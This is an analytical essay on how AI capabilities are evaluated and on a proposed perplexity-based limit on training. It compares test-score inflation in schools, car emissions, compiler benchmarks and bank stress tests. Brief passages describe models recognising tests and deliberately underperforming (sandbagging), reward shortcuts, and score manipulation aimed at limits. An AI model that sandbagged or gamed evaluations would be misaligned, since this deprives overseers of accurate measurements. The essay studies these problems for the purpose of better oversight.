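The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends different methods for different purposes in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. When a developer wants to know whether a new model is more capable than an older one, the report recommends applying the same prompting techniques to both. One of the measures it lists for such comparisons is perplexity, which needs no scaffold. To test whether a model could remove an obstacle to building a weapon, the report instead recommends "maximal capability evaluations", in which the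 evaluator tries to match what "relevant adversaries would realistically achieve", if necessary by using a version of the model that seldom refuses requests.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind similarly aims to elicit the capabilities that a "motivated bad actor" could bring out. It acknowledges that "there is no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done", since some further improvement is always possible.

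AI companies' safety frameworks leave a lot of room for interpretation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to use "appropriate" elicitation would be hard to enforce, whereas anyone could check whether a company had used a specified scaffold and 10 million tokens.

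### Models that recognise a test

AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that does so may behave differently than in ordinary use, or deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. A fixed format may make tests easier to recognise, because the wording and tools stay the same and descriptions of the test can end up in training data. This is plausible, but the scaffold and budget studies did not measure it.

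Models also often fail to recognise that they are being evaluated. In METR's tests, GPT-5 with Codex often finished a task by offering more help to a user who did not exist. METR's tester took this as a sign that the model did not realise it was in an automated evaluation.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating tests with varied prompts and comparing the results of different kinds of assessment. An evaluator can do this and still treat all models equally, for example by drawing every model's prompts from one fixed collection.

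### Publishing a pinned score beside a best-effort score

Evaluators could publish both scores. Readers could then use the pinned score to compare models and follow progress, and the best-effort score to estimate what a determined user could achieve. In the worked example, the 15-point gap between B's two scores suggests that the pinned method suits it badly. A's gap of 2 points could mean that its developer has tuned it to the pinned method, or only that no method would raise its score much further. Running A with another plain scaffold would help distinguish these explanations.

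Scoring models with a fixed elicitation method costs less than best-effort elicitation. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of running their nine main benchmarks in full at more than $47,000, and estimate that about 14 tasks from each would rank models reasonably reliably for about $8,000. Best-effort elicitation also takes skilled labour. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in one study and did less for the others. A fixed method avoids this kind of unequal treatment. Token budgets matter too, since a run that uses 50 million tokens costs about 20 times as much as one that uses 2.5 million. AISI is trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks.

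Reporting the best result from several methods also inflates the score through luck, just as reporting the best of several model versions does. Choosing the method on one half of the tasks and reporting the score on the other half would remove this inflation but make the score noisier.

Evaluators and developers would still disagree about who should do the elicitation. The developer knows the model best, but it gains from a low score when the score is subject to a limit. Outsiders have less to gain, but they often depend on what the developer tells them. For example, METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation. Best-effort scores also go out of date when someone finds a better prompt or scaffold, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or treating results as valid only for a limited time.

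A regulator would also have to decide which score is binding. If the pinned score counts, model B passes with 13 points to spare, even though its developer knows how to make it score 80%. If the best-effort score counts, B's developer could object that no real attacker would use that method or spend that much, and the regulator would need evidence about attackers to answer.

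## A current case: limiting AI training by a perplexity score

A limit on perplexity would avoid most disputes about elicitation, because measuring perplexity takes only a model and a body of text, with no scaffold or repeated attempts. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity and stay within them until they can monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with objections and figures. No such limit is in force. Both companies have published measurements of existing models, but claims about how developers would behave under a limit are predictions.

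### How perplexity is calculated

To measure perplexity, an evaluator gives a pretrained model some text it has not seen. At each point, the evaluator looks up the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the rest of the calculation, which is to take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

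L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^L.

N is the number of tokens, and L is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Suppose the text is the line of code `return total / count`, split into four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 62.5%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.47. Their average, L, is 0.69, so the perplexity is 2. The model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

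The result depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the whole line a probability of 1/16. Suppose a second model also gives the line a probability of 1/16 but splits it into six tokens:

| | Tokens | Probability of the line | Loss per token | Perplexity | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 1/16 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 6 | 1/16 | 0.46 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

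The models predict the line equally well, but B's loss per token is a third lower. If a rule forbade losses below 0.5, B would break it, while A would be well above the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. A probability of 1/16 corresponds to 4 bits, and the line has 20 characters, so both models score 0.2 bits per character.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Three OpenAI employees quickly responded that correcting for this is easy and that they were not making a specific proposal.

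Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so the test texts differ. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. But the slopes also depend on how each company's models split text into tokens. If one company's models split the same text into 50% more tokens, their loss per token is a third smaller, and so is its yearly fall. Percentage changes avoid that problem but still depend on the test text.

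### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, which means it gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 37%. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, or 47%.

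The fall was far from steady. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, had almost the same loss. The larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, and sustained improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham for METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate but only five to six months at the later one. The later rate would leave companies little time to agree on a limit before a model passed it.

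The later rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commentator gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power in quick succession. gw considers this simpler than a lasting acceleration and treats it as the default explanation, not an established fact. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help to separate the effects of bigger training runs from those of better methods.

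The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out text. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. One possible cause is that recent models train on more code, so they may have improved more at predicting code than at other things. Another is that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Its tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer tokens, so without a correction GPT-4o's loss could look slightly too high.

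Capability indices, which combine the results of many benchmarks, did not rise faster when the loss began to fall faster. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that this mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on their note, stresses that this is a hypothesis. Until someone tests it, a sudden fall in loss is weak evidence of an equally sudden rise in what finished models can do.

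### The case for common limits

Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Developers' many other methods mostly harness what the model has learned this way. Since surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, Pachocki concludes that perplexity can serve as a shared measure of general intelligence and could provide warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet.

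The measure has practical advantages too. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, grants that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A developer can calculate it before turning the raw model into an assistant. It also reflects gains in efficiency, which a limit on computing power alone would miss. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers it to such a limit because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power better.

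Extrapolating from earlier results, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2), but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki also expects the main methods of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable, and models to recognise tests more often. Pachocki therefore proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them. Developers would also set common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross the first one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

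The words "and other measurements" matter because several objections apply only to a limit based on perplexity alone. But Pachocki has not specified the other measurements or a numerical limit.

Pachocki also concedes four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as follows:

- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
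- A loss is detached from evaluations that people can act on. A figure of 0.75 does not reveal whether a model can break into a computer network. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.
- The measure leaves out advances made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach.

The size of an improvement is hard to judge because the floor is unknown. Even a perfect model could not predict some text, such as a random password in a program. If the floor were 0.60, a drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same drop would remove about a sixth.

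### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the measured loss through how they train a model or format the test. And a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

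The evidence for the first drawback is the most direct. The table combines the losses and Anthropic's own capability index, both as reported by oaoage, with the public Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
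| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 is better than o3 at predicting text but scores 12 points lower. If a rule had forbidden losses below 0.89, OpenAI could have released o3 but not GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

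Epoch's figures make it unlikely that the pattern is peculiar to Anthropic's index. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for GPT-4.5 (131 to 139) and o3 (144 to 149) do not overlap. However, some of o3's lead may be score inflation, because reinforcement-learning tasks often resemble benchmark tasks. The figures show that loss alone does not determine a model's benchmark scores, but not exactly how much more useful or dangerous the later models were.

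They are also consistent with Pachocki's claim that better pretraining makes new abilities possible. o1 and o3 may have needed a base model as good as GPT-4o's for reinforcement learning to improve them so much. The effect of a limit depends on how much developers could still improve models after pretraining stopped getting better.

### Progress at a fixed perplexity

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for open-weight models. The data cover 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained version on web text, code and miscellaneous text published after the models' training data ended, with a correction for different tokens. The next step was to fit a linear equation of the form

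ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date,

where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The coefficient c is the yearly improvement among models with the same loss, and came out at 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

If this result also held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years, for example, models would gain about 14 points instead of 27.

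Ivanov considers it far from certain that the result carries over to the leading closed models, which might depend more or less on better pretraining than open ones do. The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, but 19 models over 18 months are a small sample, and following a single laboratory's models can change the estimate considerably. The choice of test text made little difference, which partly answers the worry about measuring loss only on code but does not show that OpenAI's own curve has the right shape.

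If developers of open models trained more heavily on benchmark-like tasks each year, index scores at a fixed loss would rise faster than ability, and 6.9 points a year would overestimate real progress. All 19 models were also developed without a limit, when developers were free to improve pretraining. A limit would give developers a reason to put more into everything other than pretraining.

### How developers might respond

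The loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic come from years when the companies wanted loss to fall. Goodhart's warning applies to a rule based on these figures, because the relation between loss and ability may change once companies benefit from a higher loss.

Kaplan's prediction that effort would move to reinforcement learning follows the logic of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, except that the measured activity is penalized instead of rewarded. The penalty makes unmeasured activities more attractive. A company at the limit could no longer gain by using staff and computing power to lower its loss, but it could still use them to build more training environments, run reinforcement learning for longer, or let models reason longer before answering.

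Suppose that progress outside pretraining normally contributes 6.9 of the 13.3 points a year, as in Ivanov's figures, and that the diverted resources speed it up by half. Models would then improve by about 10.4 points a year, and the limit would slow progress by 22% instead of 48%. The speedup of half is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much diverted resources would achieve.

Kaplan is concerned with the kind of training as well as its speed. Reinforcement learning can reward shortcuts like those CAISI found, so more of it might produce models that are harder to trust at the same level of ability. This is a reasonable concern, but no one has yet tested it by comparing equally capable models trained with different mixes of the two kinds of training.

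Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect companies to keep discovering better pretraining methods even while they cannot use them. These methods could leak to a competitor. A company could also use them to catch up very quickly if the limit were lifted or the company broke it. Lorica identifies the same risk. Larsen and colleagues note that nearly every proposal for slowing AI causes a similar buildup. In their view, this makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.

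A company could also make its model look worse at predicting the test text without making it less capable. Kaplan and the AI Futures Project both raise this possibility. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to distort than most other plausible measures, unless a developer deliberately tries to distort it. That exception is serious for a perplexity limit, because the limit gives developers a reason to try.

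### Whether an imperfect limit would help

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit on perplexity, even in a simple form, if "a reasonable third party" judges it. They think this third party could fairly easily assemble one test text for all companies. Its auditors could read the training code and data, and give a suspicious model extra training to bring out any hidden ability. They expect auditors to notice flagrant manipulation, after which the companies could amend the standard. Some cases would be harder to judge, because a company may have ordinary technical reasons for a change that also worsens its score.

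A shared test text would make companies much easier to compare, but the judge would have to keep it secret. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a single leaked copy of a test can greatly improve a model's prediction of it. An accidental leak could therefore make a model appear to have exceeded the limit when its general ability had not changed. Amending the standard would also make new scores impossible to compare directly with old ones, although re-scoring old models on a new text takes little compute if companies keep them.

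The AI Futures Project thinks that neglecting reinforcement learning makes the limit incomplete but not harmful. Companies could add further restrictions later, and agreeing on a first limit might make that easier. This judgement is mostly political, and it could prove wrong if companies treated the first limit as sufficient. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They therefore rank other ways of slowing development above this one, and would prefer a version of this limit that also restricts progress in pretraining methods.

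Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models than restrict how capable a trained model may be. Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to resume. That problem would remain even with a perfect measure of ability, because Pachocki's proposal also requires a test of whether the monitoring milestone has been met.

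The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's two essays on limits names an outside verifier, whereas Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the companies. Kaplan also wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover much of what perplexity leaves out, but measuring the first two would bring back the disputes about elicitation that perplexity avoids.

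## Evidence from schools, cars, processors and banks

European carmakers and American banks have long faced regulatory tests on which they want a low score, as AI companies would under a perplexity limit. Schools and processor makers have instead been under pressure to score high.

### State tests in Kentucky and Texas

School testing is the usual illustration of Campbell's law, and much of the evidence comes from two American states. In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded or sanctioned its schools largely according to how their scores changed on a state test called KIRIS, which required pupils to carry out tasks as well as answer ordinary questions. Koretz and Barron warned that scores on this kind of test can become inflated, even though it may seem hard to coach for, if teachers and pupils concentrate on what the test contains instead of on the whole subject.

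RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998) examined whether the large gains on Kentucky's KIRIS tests reflected real learning. The main outside check was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test that carries no rewards or penalties. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. Education Week (1998) reported that by January 1998 researchers were recommending a change that would have made teachers wait at least two more years for their promised bonuses.

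*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) provides clearer figures by comparing the state's own test, TAAS, with the national one, NAEP. Pupils had to pass TAAS to graduate from high school, and the results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes how much they were paid. Teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils. Outsiders selected the schools for NAEP, and each pupil answered only part of a large pool of questions, so NAEP covered more of the subject than a single exam could.

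Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of white fourth-graders in Texas rose by 0.31 standard deviations on TAAS but by only 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on TAAS and 0.15 on NAEP. If the NAEP gains were the real improvement, more than half of the gain on TAAS was inflation. In fourth-grade maths, Texas improved much faster on NAEP than the rest of the country, though still by less than on TAAS.

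The inflation also distorted comparisons between groups. The gap between black and white pupils was large and grew slightly on NAEP, but it shrank substantially on TAAS, and by 1998 it was about half the size of the NAEP gap. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time on test preparation. Some of the best pupils had also reached the top of the TAAS scale.

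Texas published the TAAS questions after each sitting and used new ones the next year, so pupils could not have memorised the answers. But the format and content barely changed, so schools could drill pupils on the kinds of questions that kept appearing. Klein and colleagues considered this explanation plausible but did not establish the cause. The language models that Spiesberger and colleagues trained on reworded benchmark questions showed a similar pattern.

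Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils had taken TAAS. Some of the correlations were:

| Pair of tests | Among pupils | Among school averages |
|---|---|---|
| Independent science test and independent maths test | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS maths and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| TAAS maths and independent maths test | 0.46 | 0.02 |

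A school's average in TAAS maths predicted its average in TAAS reading well but did not predict its average on the other maths test. The 20 schools came from one part of the state and were not a representative sample. With so few schools, the correlation of 0.02 between the two maths tests is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.43 to 0.46. Still, the state test seems to have been a poor way to rank these schools, whereas the ImageNet re-tests barely changed the order of the image classifiers.

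Another RAND team had earlier praised Texas's NAEP gains. That team compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues checked whether TAAS and NAEP results agreed. Both papers could be right, because Texas could have had better schools than similar states and also an inflated state test. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* nevertheless describes the two papers as directly in conflict.

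### Audit questions inside a familiar test

NAEP is hard to use as a check on a state test. Klein and colleagues note that it skips some years, subjects and grades, and doesn't give scores for individual schools. Pupils may also try less hard when nothing depends on the result. Daniel Koretz and other researchers therefore proposed building the check into the state test, using audit questions that cover the same material in an unfamiliar way.

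If a state test's questions about the area of a triangle always show it with its base at the bottom, an audit question could turn the triangle on its side or describe it in words. Pupils who understand area should be able to answer either question, but those who have only practised with the usual drawing may get the audit question wrong.

Audit questions may be harder for everyone, so the evaluator needs a comparison group. Suppose pupils at typical schools get 70% of the familiar questions right and 62% of the audit questions, a difference of 8 points. Pupils at another school get 82% and 60%, a difference of 22. The extra 14 points are evidence that this school's score depends heavily on familiarity. If the typical schools coach their pupils too, the calculation understates how much familiarity inflates the school's score.

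Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tried this in three pilot studies, using maths tests in which earlier research had documented inflation. In many of the trials, the difference in performance between familiar and audit questions varied with factors that researchers had previously linked to test preparation. This is encouraging because it happened despite strong biases in the trials that made inflation harder to detect.

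The method should work for language models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in effect used audit questions when they removed the lettered answers from MMLU, and they found that newer models no longer had a significant lead. An evaluator could add such questions to an existing benchmark and test every model on them. But a developer who saw the questions could train models on them, so they would soon stop being unfamiliar.

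### Laboratory and on-road emissions of European cars

The EU has had standards for new cars' carbon dioxide emissions since 2009. The standards rely on official figures from a laboratory test, so a manufacturer benefits from a low result. The test followed a fixed pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) until the EU began to replace it in 2017.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with fuel records that drivers had entered on the website Spritmonitor. ICCT (2024) covers cars with combustion engines, including hybrids, and converts recent figures to the old test cycle. Between 2009 and 2022, official emissions fell by 28 grams per kilometre, from 146 to 118, but on-road emissions fell by only 10, from 172 to 162. The gap grew from about 18% of the official figure to about 37%.

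Cars normally burn more fuel on the road than in a laboratory because drivers use air conditioning and carry luggage. If this gap were constant, it would not matter much for comparing cars from different years. The growth of the gap is stronger evidence than the gap itself that manufacturers were fitting their cars to the test.

The replacement, known as WLTP, aims to represent real driving better. It roughly halved the gap, according to CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier*. But it did not remove the reason for the gap, which then began to grow again. For cars registered in Germany, the gap rose from 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*.

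European regulators have also added checks outside the laboratory. In the "dieselgate" scandal of 2015, which the ICCT helped to uncover, Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory test and fully switched on the pollution controls only during it. This closely resembles an AI model that recognises a test and behaves differently. EU rules now require on-road tests for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. For carbon dioxide, according to the European Commission, national authorities have a separate duty to test cars already in use and verify their official emissions values.

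New cars registered since 2021 also have a built-in meter that records fuel use and distance. In March 2024, the Commission published the first results from these meters, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7% more than their official values and diesel cars 18.1% more, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. CarExpert reports that plug-in hybrids emitted more than three times their official values. Much of that gap comes from a scoring rule that assumes drivers run these cars on battery power far more than they do.

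The Commission's figures are higher than the ICCT's 14%, although the cars are almost the same age. The ICCT relied on drivers who keep fuel records, while the Commission had meter readings from 617,194 cars, or 7.2% of those first registered that year. The result of an independent check also depends on its protocol. Coverage has since improved, and *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, analyses meter data from 7.7 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023.

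EU law also requires the Commission to find a way to stop the gap from growing, and the ICCT expects the meter data to make this possible by 2027. If a manufacturer's gap grew from 10% to 15%, a regulator could raise the manufacturer's official emissions by about 4.5%, which would cancel the benefit of fitting the cars more closely to the laboratory test.

### Compilers tuned to one benchmark program

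Processor and computer makers publish scores on benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). SPEC's CPU 2017 package supplies 43 benchmarks, based on real applications, as source code. Their speed depends partly on the compiler, the software that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Improving a compiler is a little like training an AI model, because it can speed up software in general or only the benchmark programs.

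SPEC's rules allow an optimisation if it helps a class of programs larger than a single benchmark. In February 2024, SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had broken this rule. The compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one program, xalancbmk, with an optimisation that had "narrow applicability", according to the notice quoted in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* reports that an internal audit led to the finding and that SPEC attached the notice to about 2,600 results.

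SPEC's way of combining results limits what a manufacturer can gain from such a trick. The overall score for running many copies of integer programs is the geometric mean of ten results. Doubling the speed of one program multiplies the overall score by

2^(1/10) ≈ 1.07,

a gain of 7%. With an ordinary average of ten equal results, the gain would be 10%. Even 7% could mislead a buyer choosing between two similar servers.

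SPEC retired CPU 2017 in November 2026, after releasing CPU 2026. In the last months before that, anyone who wanted SPEC to publish a CPU 2017 result also had to submit a CPU 2026 result for the same configuration. SPEC did this to fill its website with new results, but the pairs also help users relate old scores to new ones. The comparison is imperfect because the compiler and its settings could differ between the two submissions.

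AI evaluators could borrow SPEC's criterion and accept training on the test task if it improved a wider class of work than the benchmark. An auditor can inspect a compiler's transformation, or switch it off and measure the difference, but can't switch off what a finished neural network learned from practising on GitHub issues. An AI auditor would instead have to compare the model's gains on the benchmark with its gains on other work. SPEC's ruling also came late enough to cover results from 2022 and 2023. If an AI evaluator took that long, the model would probably be obsolete.

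### The argument over publishing bank stress tests

Every year, the US Federal Reserve estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in a severe recession. It writes a hypothetical scenario, such as a fall in house prices and a rise in unemployment, and uses its own models to calculate the losses. A bank with a larger projected loss generally has to hold more capital, so banks have an incentive to look safe.

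How much the Fed should reveal about its stress tests has been in dispute for years. Until 2018, it described its models only broadly. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) reports that from 2019 the Fed disclosed more about certain equations and showed how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios. It still kept part of the models secret. Banking groups sued in December 2024 for more transparency and a say in the rules. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish the models and take public comments on both the models and the scenarios.

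Fed governor Barr (2025) opposed the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. Barr expects banks to buy assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and to adopt temporary hedges that reduce losses in the test but would be hard to maintain in a crisis. If many banks chose the same assets, the system would become more fragile. Banks might also rely on the Fed's models instead of developing their own. Barr also expects the comments to push capital requirements down, because banks would object to whatever raised their requirements and ignore errors in their favour.

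Supporters argue that banks and the public will trust a test more if they can inspect it, and that comments from both will improve it (Federal Reserve, 2025). A Fed official quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, acknowledged the danger of gaming but said that regular examinations could guard against it. Bank supervisors can look at a bank's portfolio and require changes, but most AI evaluators have no such power over a developer.

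Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse both sides of the problem. If the regulator reveals its model, banks can game it. If the regulator keeps it secret, banks may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. For example, suppose an investment earns a bank 10 if it passes the test and costs it 30 if it fails. If its chance of passing is p, it will invest only when

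10p − 30(1 − p) > 0, so p > 75%.

A bank that puts its chances of passing the regulator's secret test at 70% will give up even a good investment. If it could see the regulator's model, it would know whether it would pass, but it would also invest when the model had missed a serious risk. The regulator can encourage investment by keeping the test secret but making it easier. Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure may still be better, for example when banks are very willing to take risks or when capital shortfalls are not very costly.

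This resembles Lazear's result that secrecy can make people give up instead of preparing for everything. An AI developer facing a secret test for dangerous biology might similarly remove useful medical knowledge from a model to avoid failing. But the case for secrecy is stronger where a missed danger could be catastrophic.

In September 2026, the Fed adopted the reforms by six votes to one, with Barr against. It will seek comments every year and average each bank's results over two years, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* adds that the comments will cover scenarios and major changes to the models, and that averaging begins in 2028. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. That should make it less useful for a bank to prepare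 for only one shock.

The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Averaging two years of results could by itself have about that effect. If chance errors are independent from year to year, with standard deviation σ, the difference between two consecutive results has a standard deviation of √2 σ. Consecutive two-year averages share a year, so they differ by half the difference between the newest and oldest results, and the standard deviation falls to √2 σ/2. The drawback is that half of each score describes the bank as it was a year earlier.

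Any score inflation is much harder to measure for banks than for pupils or cars, because only a real crisis would show how banks perform in one. Barr calculated that three of the proposed model changes would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. That figure measures the effect of more lenient models, before any gaming, and the Fed expected another change to offset most of it. The Fed accepted in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

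In June 2026, the banks' total projected capital fell less than in any test since a 2020 reform, according to Campbell's *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. This is weak evidence of gaming, since the banks may have been stronger and Barr had described the proposed scenario as one of the milder ones. The Fed had also postponed new capital requirements until 2027 so it could consider comments on the models. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) cited the delay as a sign that public consultation was already making the tests stagnate.

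### How AI models differ from pupils, cars and banks

AI developers can prepare for a test much faster than schools or carmakers can. A Texas school had one TAAS sitting a year to learn from, and a carmaker needs years to develop a new engine. An AI developer can run a public benchmark thousands of times, copy the best model, modify it and try again. The gap for German cars took four years to grow by 6 points under the new test cycle. A developer that retrains its model every month could go through 48 rounds in that time. The European experience suggests that a new AI test will need checking soon after its introduction, but it is not a reliable guide to how quickly the scores will become inflated.

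Copying also makes AI models easier to check. Klein and colleagues had to compare the fourth-graders of 1994 with different children in 1998. Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities from the test, which may account for some of the apparent improvement. An evaluator who still has access to a two-year-old AI model can test it and its successor on the same audit questions on the same day. Answering the questions doesn't change the model unless someone later trains it on the record of the test. The evaluator can also repeat the test many times to average out chance, which a school could not do with a child.

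It is harder to find something to check AI scores against. A fuel meter measures, in grams per kilometre, the same quantity that the laboratory test tries to predict, and almost everyone agrees on what it means. AI users want help with very different kinds of work, so no single measurement can provide that check for a general-purpose model. Companies can measure whether a coding assistant saves their programmers time, but they can't infer much from the result about its value to a doctor. Regulators enforcing a limit on dangerous capabilities would be in much the same position as the Fed, because they might not discover an ability that the test missed until someone used it to do harm.

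## Held-out, rotating and randomised tests: how well they have worked

Evaluators of general-purpose AI have no direct measure of real-world performance, comparable to a car's fuel meter, to check their scores against. They can still make a test harder to prepare for by hiding its questions, replacing them on a schedule or drawing them at random. The table shows how far each design blocks the four routes by which a test can influence a model.

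| Design | Contamination | Training on the test task | Choosing versions by score | Fitting the prompt or scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | Blocked until the questions leak | Open | Open if developers see many scores | Harder, since developers can't run the test themselves |
| Rotating questions | Limited to questions already published | Open | Lucky gains vanish when the questions change | Open if the format stays the same |
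| Random draw from a secret pool | Slower, as each draw exposes part of the pool | Open, but a varied pool rewards broader training | Lucky gains vanish at the next draw | Open if the format stays the same |
| Variants made from templates | Memorised answers stop working | Open, and easier if the generator is public | Luck with the numbers vanishes, luck with the templates stays | Open |

No design in the table stops a developer from training on the test task, and a whole industry now sells such tasks.

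### How hidden questions leak

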